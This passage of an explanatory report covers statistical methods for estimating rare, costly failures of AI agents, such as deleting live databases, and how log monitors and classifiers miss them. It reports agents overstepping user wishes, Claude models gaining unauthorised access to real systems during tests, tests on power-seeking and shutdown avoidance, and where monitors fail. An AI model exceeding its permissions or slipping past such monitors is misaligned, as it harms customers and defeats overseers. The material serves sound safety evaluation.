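A target of one disaster in 100,000 runs is much less demanding. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that normally act rarely but can be tested quickly, and an agent can be one of these. If a run takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies working in parallel on imitation databases could finish 300,000 runs in 50 hours. The vendor would still have to check what each run did to the data. The imitation tasks would also have to resemble customers' real ones because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. For a target of one in 100 million, this method would take about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

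Some engineers think this pessimism goes too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The more developed reply is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which builds on *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). An assessor states only the part of a prior that they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the system meets its design goal. The method then finds the least favourable result across all priors compatible with that statement.

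Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Under classical statistics, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without one. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than that needs only 69 million miles. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million, so the method can demand more evidence than the classical one. When there have been no failures, their result reduces to

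n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

where p is the rate the assessor wants to rule out, ε is the design goal and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets that goal. For an agent with p at one in 100,000 and ε at one in a million, the runs needed are:

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

This meaningfully reduces the number of runs a confident assessor needs, but one failure can eliminate the reduction. After a failure, the least favourable prior is one under which a safe agent would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent isn't safe. An assessor with 90% prior confidence who considers one in a billion the lowest possible failure rate would need about a million runs with one failure, compared with 474,000 under the classical bound. Failure-free runs also can't support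 any claim stronger than the original design goal.

The dispute is then about where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. For an agent, this could be a small program that refuses every deletion of live data. Confidence in that program would be much easier to justify than confidence in a language model. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to justify priors strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) notes that the least favourable prior changes with the data, the statistical model and the claim, so an assessor cannot pick one cautious prior and reuse it everywhere.

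*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies related ideas to language models with a method called HIP-LLM. The method sorts tasks into domains such as coding and law, then into subdomains such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when some have few tests. The method weights each category by how often people use it and calculates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. It starts from a range of priors and reports the resulting range of answers. For the three assessors above, the range after 300,000 clean runs would be one in 25,000 to one in 434,000, which shows readers how much uncertainty remains.

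HIP-LLM suits isolated questions better than agents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session and that the scoring never misses a failure. They say agents violate the first assumption when they use memory and tools. They mention a remedy from industrial software, treating a whole sequence of connected steps as a single trial. Counting runs instead of tool calls does this, but one run can still affect the next.

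Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, safety software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and any further reliability had to come from separate protection. A customer could use backups as that separate protection. Suppose 30,000 runs pass without a disastrous deletion, and 300 test restores all succeed. The upper bounds, each at 95% confidence, are one in 10,000 for a deletion and one in 100 for a failed restore. Together they bound the rate of permanent loss at one in a million, with at least 90% confidence. Testing that rate directly at 95% confidence would take 3 million runs without a permanent loss.

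Multiplying the rate of disastrous deletions by the restore's failure rate in tests works only if the restore is no more likely to fail after a disastrous deletion than in the tests. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several versions of a program and choosing the output by vote. They cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted its backups, so no number of successful test restores would have revealed the risk.

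## Estimating failures rarer or costlier than any yet seen

Simple bounds on the rate of severe failures use only whether each run ended in one. A vendor that tests an agent in 1,000 situations and sees no severe failure can therefore claim little more than that the rate is below one in 330. It can learn more by measuring how likely the agent was to fail in each situation. Estimating the size of losses is a separate problem, because the largest loss so far may be much smaller than the largest one to come.

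### The chance of failure from one starting point

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that starts twice from the same instruction, files and permissions may act differently each time. The *elicitation probability* of a starting point is the chance that the agent behaves badly from there. If 999 of 1,000 starting points carry no risk and the last has an elicitation probability of 1%, the average failure rate across all of them is one in 100,000. A tester who ran the agent once from each starting point would see no failure 99% of the time, but 1,000 runs from the risky one would produce about ten failures.

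Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in deployment from a much smaller test. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test input. The tester can run the model many times or, more cheaply, read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad output.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which puts probabilities that differ by many powers of ten on a manageable scale. One in a million becomes −2.63 and 1% becomes −1.53.
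3. Rank the scores and keep the ten highest. With 1,000 inputs, roughly one input in 1,000 should reach the top score and one in 100 the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of inputs above it.
5. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in deployment, then convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many distributions, the share of values above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls roughly linearly. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way.

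In the following invented test of 1,000 inputs, the fitted score rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of inputs.

| Number of inputs | Score that one of them should reach | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 1 in 8,300 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1 in 420 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 1 in 58 | Forecast |

No tested input came close to producing failures regularly, but the line implies that the worst of 100,000 inputs would produce a failure about once in 58 attempts.

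### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information, using four older Anthropic models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 inputs, they forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

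The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. A vendor would probably care more about the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every deployment input once. With 1,000 test inputs, the average error in estimating aggregate risk was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk can be high when no single input is very risky.

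The study tested agent actions only through multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given up to 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 0.19 on questions where no test instruction had yet made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Forecasts of how many instructions would make the bad answer more likely were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for forecasts based on the bell curve.

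These are good forecasts of which of two written answers a model will pick. But the model never used a tool, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that its answers might not match its behaviour on more open-ended tasks. For example, an agent could choose the safe answer every time and still delete the wrong folder during a long task.

Later tests on real messages were less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to user messages marked as toxic and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace such errors to three sources. When the forecast uses ten scores, random noise usually makes it too high. The shape of the model's tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of input missing from the test makes it too low.

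Test sets that miss dangerous inputs are a serious problem for agents. Suppose one run in 5,000 has access to a token that can delete a live database, as the PocketOS run did. A random sample of 1,000 test runs has an 82% chance of including no such runs, but 100,000 production runs would include about 20. The line might fit the test runs perfectly and still greatly underestimate the risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one version without the safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore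 uses only training signals that would lower a risk score.

### Making failures more common in a test

Even one small elicitation probability is expensive to measure. If an agent deletes the database in one of 100,000 runs from some starting point, 1,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly include no deletion. *Importance sampling* gets around this by testing an altered agent that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. Each failed run receives a weight:

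weight = probability of that run under the original agent ÷ its probability under the altered agent

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose the altered agent deletes the database in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those 100 runs was 10,000 times less likely under the original agent, so its weight is 0.0001. The estimate from only 1,000 runs is then 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or one failure in 100,000 runs.

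In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to harmful answers. They add a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals, which makes it refuse less often. To keep the altered model from differing too much from the original, they either blend the two or switch back to the original after the first few words. On 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

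Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 wordings. A vendor that tests one version of "delete the unused volumes" may learn little about what happens when customers phrase the request differently. It would need to test many wordings and combine the results. Angell and colleagues did this by using some of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest.

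Importance sampling becomes less reliable as runs get longer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the original model's probability is divided by the altered model's, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If the altered model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% lower than the original does, the weight is about 23,000. One such run could dominate the estimate. Many agent runs are much longer than 1,000 tokens.

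The altered agent may also fail in a different way from the original. Suppose nine in ten of the original agent's deletions come from a mistyped path and the rest from a reset command, but the altered agent's deletions almost always come from the reset command. Most tests would then include only deletions by reset, and the estimate would be about a tenth of the true rate. The weights would look stable, so the tester would have no warning.

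Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to solve both problems. They retrain the model to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving further from the original model than necessary. They cite the deletion of a production database as one motivation, but they test much simpler events, such as whether a particular word appears in a text of up to 50 tokens. For such events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, their method, including retraining, needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest reduction was 11-fold. Common events took more computing to measure this way than by ordinary sampling.

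Yang and colleagues used such simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For a realistic agent failure, nobody has a true rate to compare with the estimate. This lack of a check matters because a method that does well on one problem can do poorly on another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different sampling method to study texts from a small story-writing model that are unusual by measures such as readability. With 8 million generated texts, it reports reaching properties estimated to occur once in 100 trillion samples. When Yang and colleagues tried that method on their word events, with slightly more computing than their own method used, it found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000.

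Some methods also return exactly zero when their search finds no failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares estimators on small models and finds that the best one depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice when underestimates are much more harmful, as they usually would be for a vendor deciding whether to give an agent delete rights.

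### Searching for risky inputs

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and look for the inputs on which it fails. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, do this with the *cross-entropy method*. They use maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gives about 100,000 versions of each problem. The method works as follows:

1. Fill each blank at random, with every value equally likely.
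2. Run the model and keep the versions it gets wrong.
3. Make the values that appear in those failures somewhat more likely in the next round, using weights to allow for how often the search has already chosen them.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in some versions drawn from the original distribution, then estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

The method works because failures often cluster. For one model, 82% of the failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. The largest saving was 156-fold, but most were less than tenfold, and some were close to zero. The 156-fold saving depended on having the model answer each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer, which filters out random mistakes. With four answers, the saving on the same problem was about 6%. An agent that acts without a vote may make more scattered mistakes, and Kim and colleagues expect their method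 to work less well in that case.

Even so, some agent failures look suitable for this kind of search. The reported deletion of 48,000 files depended on Windows junctions inside a folder. A vendor could vary the operating system, kind of folder link, token permissions and backup location in a cleanup task, and the search might find the dangerous combination after a few rounds. But it can only find combinations that somebody thought to include.

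### Heavy-tailed losses

These methods estimate how often an agent fails, but the expected loss also depends on the average cost of a failure. The earlier example assumed that every disaster cost $250,000. In practice, the loss from a deletion could range from an afternoon's work to the whole business.

When losses have a *heavy tail*, very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The simplest model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

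(θ ÷ x)^α

Here θ is the smallest loss counted and α is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare, but if α is 1.2, it is only 16 times as rare. The mean loss is θ × α ÷ (α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because very large losses don't become rare quickly enough to offset their size.

Real losses seldom follow this formula across their whole range, so statisticians usually model only those above a high threshold. The *generalised Pareto distribution* gives the chance that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than x:

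(1 + ξx ÷ β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets the kind of tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) describes the tail as heavy when ξ is positive, light when ξ is zero, and limited to a fixed maximum when ξ is negative. For a heavy tail, the index α is 1/ξ. A theorem shows that, for a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this form, so insurers can use it without knowing what produced the losses.

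*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of the index. The estimates for cyber losses are 0.6 to 0.7. Those for operational losses at banks, such as losses from fraud or failed systems, range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight bank estimates are below 1, but only two are significantly so. Agent failures resemble both kinds of loss, though their index could differ.

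### What 20 incidents can show

Suppose a vendor has records of 20 severe failures that each cost at least $10,000. To estimate the index with the *Hill estimator*, the vendor divides each loss by $10,000, takes the logarithm of each result, averages the logarithms and inverts the average. If the average is 0.83, the index is 1 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.2.

The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of incidents, or 1.2 ÷ √20 = 0.27. The 95% interval is therefore 1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.27, or about 0.7 to 1.7. The mean loss is $24,000 at an index of 1.7, $60,000 at 1.2, and infinite at 1 or below, so the vendor can't tell from 20 incidents whether the mean is finite. If the estimate stayed at 1.2, the vendor would need about 140 incidents to rule out an index of 1.

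It would probably need many more records than that. Chen and Wang describe a rule of thumb that uses only the largest 1% to 5% of losses, since smaller ones may follow a different pattern. Getting twenty losses in the tail would then take 400 to 2,000 losses in total. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that even when an infinite-mean model fits a real dataset best, nobody can be certain that it produced the data.

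If a vendor averages its past losses instead of using the model, its estimate of the mean will usually be too low. Suppose the index really is 1.2, so the true mean is $60,000. Only one incident in 250 costs more than $1 million, yet those incidents make up 40% of the mean. A record of 20 incidents has a 92% chance of including none of them, and the average loss in such records is about $36,000. A few unlucky vendors would have averages far above $60,000, which would offset the low ones and make the estimates correct on average across all vendors, even though most would be too low.

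### When damage has a limit

An agent can damage only what it can reach, so a customer's losses have a cap, which makes the mean loss finite. The following table shows the mean loss for the invented incidents, counting any loss above the cap as equal to the cap.

| Tail index | No cap | Cap of $10 million | Cap of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Infinite | $241,000 | $1.03 million |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | $47,000 | $55,000 |
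| 1.7 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The cap makes the mean finite but leaves most of the uncertainty. Across the interval for the index, the mean still varies tenfold with a cap of $10 million and more than fortyfold with a cap of $1 billion. If the index is below 1, the mean depends heavily on the cap, so the vendor has to know how much its agents could destroy in the worst case.

Past losses rarely reveal the maximum possible loss. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes this point about pandemics, whose deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Until losses approach a limit that high, they look the same as losses with no limit.

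Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, offer a way to include a known cap. If losses Y lie between L and H, they convert each one to

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

This barely changes losses far below the cap but stretches those near it, so Z has no upper limit. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to Z, converts the result back and calculates the mean of Y, called the *shadow mean*. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) does this for deaths in wars. With the lower thresholds, the shadow mean was almost three times the average of the recorded wars. That ratio may not apply to agents, but the average of their recorded losses is also too low because the worst possible cases are missing from the record.

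A customer can lower the cap on its losses. At PocketOS, the same request would have done much less damage if the token had not had access to the backups. A contract that limits the vendor's liability to a $200 subscription fee caps only the vendor's losses. The customer's losses stay just as heavy-tailed, and the vendor has less reason to study them.

### Using these methods on production agents

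Estimating an elicitation probability requires many runs from the same starting point, but each production run happens only once. To repeat it, the vendor has to rebuild the files, permissions and tool responses in an isolated copy, which can also be used to test a fix. At ten minutes a run, running an agent 10,000 times from each of 1,000 starting points would take about ten weeks on 1,000 parallel copies. A 20-fold saving from importance sampling would cut that to three and a half days, if the weights stayed stable over runs of that length. So far, Angell and colleagues have tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and they only sketch an extension to longer exchanges.

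A program can reliably detect a database deletion by comparing a copied database before and after a run. Harmful text is harder to detect reliably. Angell and colleagues relied on another model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and that model's mistakes affect their estimates.

All the frequency estimates assume that future use will resemble the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in how people use a model, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. They suggest continually updating the forecast with recent usage, which would help with gradual changes but not immediately after a vendor gives its agent a new tool.

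The methods also need different kinds of access. Angell and Yang both alter the model, which requires access to its internal parameters. Vendors have this access, but customers of closed models do not. These customers can still run an agent repeatedly and count the failures. They can also use the search of Kim and colleagues, because its weights depend on how often each input comes up, not on the model's own probabilities. Customers are often better placed than the vendor to know how often inputs come up and what a loss would cost them.

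The best candidate may be a company whose agent does one dangerous job every night. The company could run that night's job 10,000 times on copies of the database and check each result. If none of the runs destroyed data, the elicitation probability for that night's job would be below about one in 3,300, with 95% confidence. The next night's job would start from different data, so its elicitation probability could be different.

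## Searching usage logs for severe failures

Running an agent on copies of a company's data covers only the situations somebody thought to rebuild. Failures in real use leave traces in the logs, but a busy vendor's logs are too long for people to read in full. The vendor needs a *monitor*, a program or model that reads agent activity and flags suspected failures. The monitor's *miss rate* is the share of real failures it doesn't flag, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it flags.

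### False alarms among millions of tool calls

Suppose a vendor's logs contain 10 million tool calls, of which 100 were severe failures. The vendor's monitor misses 17% of severe failures and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other calls.

| | Severe failures | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| In the logs | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 83 | About 40,000 |
| Not flagged | 17 | About 9,960,000 |

Only about one in 480 flagged calls is a severe failure. If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged call, checking them all will take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The other 17 failures are among almost 10 million unflagged calls that nobody will check.

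The monitor raises so many false alarms because harmless calls outnumber failures by 100,000 to one. For half of the flagged calls to be real failures, the false-positive rate would have to fall almost 500-fold, to about one in 120,000. A monitor that caught every failure would add only 17 to the list of flagged calls, and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

Flagging whole runs instead of single calls doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. If they occur at random, a harmless run of 100 calls has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a harmless run of 1,000 calls has a 98% chance.

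Both error rates in this example come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Auto mode lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. A model called the classifier blocks or allows each action, except for some low-risk ones, such as reading a file, that skip this check. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. In a separate test, it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

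Nine misses out of 52 give a 95% interval of about 8% to 30% for the miss rate, so the monitor in the example might flag 70 to 92 of the 100 failures. The true miss rate could also lie outside that range. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test included no failures that everyone had overlooked. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier, and a classifier usually does better on cases it was tuned on than on new ones.

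In the same evaluation, the classifier did better on invented failures, missing 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes later tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to real traffic. A vendor that tests its monitor only on invented failures could greatly overestimate how many real ones the monitor will find.

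In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the agent's explanations keeps them from influencing the classifier to approve an action, and Anthropic found that adding them and the tools' responses made the results worse. But these inputs would seriously handicap the classifier in the case of the missing invoices. Its input would show a customer asking for unused volumes to be deleted and an agent deleting six, and the call that destroyed the invoices would look like the other five.

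### Reviewing in stages

A vendor can reduce the work by running a cheap check on every record, a careful check on the records that the cheap one flags, and human review on whatever remains. Auto mode's classifier combines the two automatic checks. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it considers the action again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Applied to the 10 million calls, Anthropic's error rates for each stage would give these results:

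| Stage | Severe failures still flagged | Harmless calls still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 93 | 850,000 |
| Careful check | 83 | 40,000 |

The careful check removes about 95% of the false alarms but also discards ten real failures. If a quick check costs 0.01 cents per call and a careful one 0.2 cents, the two stages together cost about $2,700, compared with $20,000 for carefully checking all 10 million calls. No later stage can recover a failure that the quick check missed, so the vendor should set the quick check to flag too many calls rather than too few.

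Auto mode has to decide before the action happens, but a vendor searching old logs can also use what happened afterwards. Suppose a third check looks for signs of damage in the following month, such as a restored backup or an angry message. It might reduce the 40,000 false alarms to 400 and keep 60 of the 83 failures. A person could then review all 460 records in about 38 hours. The 23 lost failures would probably be the ones that nobody had noticed yet, so the vendor should still review a sample of the records that the check removed.

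Human reviewers miss failures too. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the agent's requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

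A reviewer whose job is to find dangerous commands should do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk and weren't told what the study was measuring. But a reviewer who reads 480 records for each real failure also sees one harmless item after another, which made the testers less attentive. The vendor can measure reviewers' attentiveness by adding known failures to the review queue and counting how many they find.

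### Estimating the total from samples

A vendor doesn't have to find every failure to estimate how many there were. It can divide the records into groups, review a random sample from each group and give each failure it finds a weight:

weight = records in the group ÷ records reviewed

A failure with a weight of 10 stands for itself and nine others that the vendor didn't review. Adding up the weights gives the estimated total number of failures. In the following example, the vendor groups the unflagged calls by whether they could have deleted or overwritten live data.

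| Group | Calls | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Unflagged, could destroy live data | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All others | 9,860,000 | 1,000 | 9,860 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 15,000 | | 10 | 100 |

This takes 1,250 hours, well under half the time needed to review every flagged call, and gives an estimated miss rate of 20%. If the vendor instead drew the 15,000 calls at random from all 10 million, it would have an 86% chance of finding no failures.

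The estimate of 20 missed failures is based on two cases, and the method used for small counts of disasters gives an upper bound of 6.30 × 10, or 63. The last group is more uncertain, because one failure in its sample would add 9,860 to the total, and even with none, the upper bound is about 30,000 failures. The vendor would need to review about 300,000 of these calls to bring that bound down to 100, so it needs another reason to believe that this group is safe, such as evidence that the hosting platform would have refused any deletion in those runs.

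### Comparing two monitors

A vendor can also estimate how many failures it has missed by running two different monitors on the same records. Suppose people confirm that one monitor found 40 severe failures, the other found 30, and 20 of these were the same. The second monitor found 20 of the first one's 40, so it seems to catch half of all failures. If its 30 are half, the total is 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

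Together the monitors found 50 different failures, which leaves an estimated ten that both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about ten in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the second monitor is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not the first monitor caught it. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there were another 40 failures like the deleted invoices, with nothing suspicious in the transcript. Neither monitor would flag them, so the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60 even though the true total would be 100.

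The August study can be used to check this method because the true total, 1,053, is known. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Testers and classifier therefore both stopped 137 commands, which brings the totals to 143 for testers and 937 for the classifier. Treating them as two monitors gives an estimate of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978. That is only 7% too low, but it implies that 35 commands got past both, when the real number was 110. The classifier blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused but only 88% of those they approved, so some commands were easier for both to recognise.

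Two monitors built on the same model would probably overlap even more. If they shared 28 of their finds instead of 20, the estimate would be 43, barely more than the 42 they had found between them. A monitor that looks for deletions and another that looks for leaked passwords would have few finds in common, which would make the estimate too high instead.

The most useful second source doesn't depend on the transcript. Support tickets, restored backups and the hosting platform's deletion log can reveal failures that look harmless in the agent's own record. If a vendor uses support tickets to trace 30 confirmed losses and finds that its monitor flagged only 12 of them, the monitor is missing many of the failures that customers notice. The vendor still wouldn't know about losses that the monitor didn't flag and customers didn't notice.

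### Combining human and model labels

If the vendor knows a monitor's error rates, it can estimate the failure rate from the share of records that the monitor flags:

share flagged = F + (1 − M − F) × q

Here F is the false-positive rate, M is the miss rate and q is the disaster rate. In the example, the monitor flagged 40,083 of 10 million calls. With F at 0.4% and M at 17%, solving for q gives the correct rate of one in 100,000.

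For rare failures, though, this calculation is extremely sensitive to F. If the vendor estimated F at 0.39%, it would calculate about 1,300 failures instead of 100, and at 0.41% it would get a negative number. A test on 10,000 harmless calls, like the one for auto mode, can only narrow F to between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three rates together and limit how far the monitor's error rates can stray from what is plausible. Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood estimation*, works as follows:

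1. People label a small random sample of records, and the monitor labels the same records.
2. The monitor alone labels a much larger set.
3. The small sample gives a plausible range for each of the monitor's error rates. Shen and colleagues use ranges that have a 75% probability of containing the true rate, starting from a flat prior.
4. A program finds the failure rate and error rates, within those ranges, that make all the observed labels most probable.

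*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* was presented in an early version at workshops of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract describes limits on the monitor's error rates as a third source of information, alongside the human and model labels. A vendor could take these limits from earlier tests of the monitor.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe replies from a language model. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when they grouped records by the monitor's confidence and estimated each group separately. The method improved estimates most when there were few human labels. However, if the ranges exclude the true error rates, the estimate will be biased, and adding more records won't correct the bias.

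Failures in those tests were far more common than one in 100,000. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 human-labeled calls would have a 99% chance of including no failures. The plausible range for the miss rate would then be 12.5% to 87.5%, which is no better than a guess. The sample would probably include about four false alarms, giving a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.8% for the false-positive rate, F, a difference of about 50,000 calls in 10 million. Shen and colleagues show, in a simplified version of their method, that errors in F matter most when failures are rare. At one failure in 100,000 calls, a small error in F biases the result about 100,000 times as much as an equal error in the miss rate.

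The method is therefore better suited to common faults, such as code that doesn't run, or to records that earlier checks have already filtered to contain a higher share of failures, and it can't replace a search for severe failures.

### Searches of AI companies' internal records

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

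Even if "tens of millions" meant only 10 million, moderate alerts would have come from at most about one run in 10,000. Since no top-level cases were detected, the rule of three would put the rate of detected cases below one in 3.3 million. But OpenAI reserves that level for serious misalignment, such as an agent carrying out a coherent hidden plan. An agent that deletes a database by mistake has no such plan, so we can infer little from the zero count about the failures that customers are likely to fear most.

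OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is a two-monitor comparison, with employees as the second monitor, and its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, the monitor could have flagged them all and still have a miss rate of up to 26%. Employees also probably reported the more obvious cases.

Anthropic ran a much larger search, but for a narrower kind of failure. In July 2026, it reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

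In September, Anthropic reported that this review had missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

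The July review missed the fourth incident because its transcript was not in the set that Anthropic searched, so even a perfect monitor would not have caught it. A low miss rate is of little use to a vendor without a complete list of where its agents run and where their logs go.

The wider search found all four known incidents, which is a useful but weak check of its reliability. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. The first stage also looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that wiped a local disk. The result is strong evidence about one kind of incident in records that Anthropic held in full, but it doesn't show how often severe failures happen in general.

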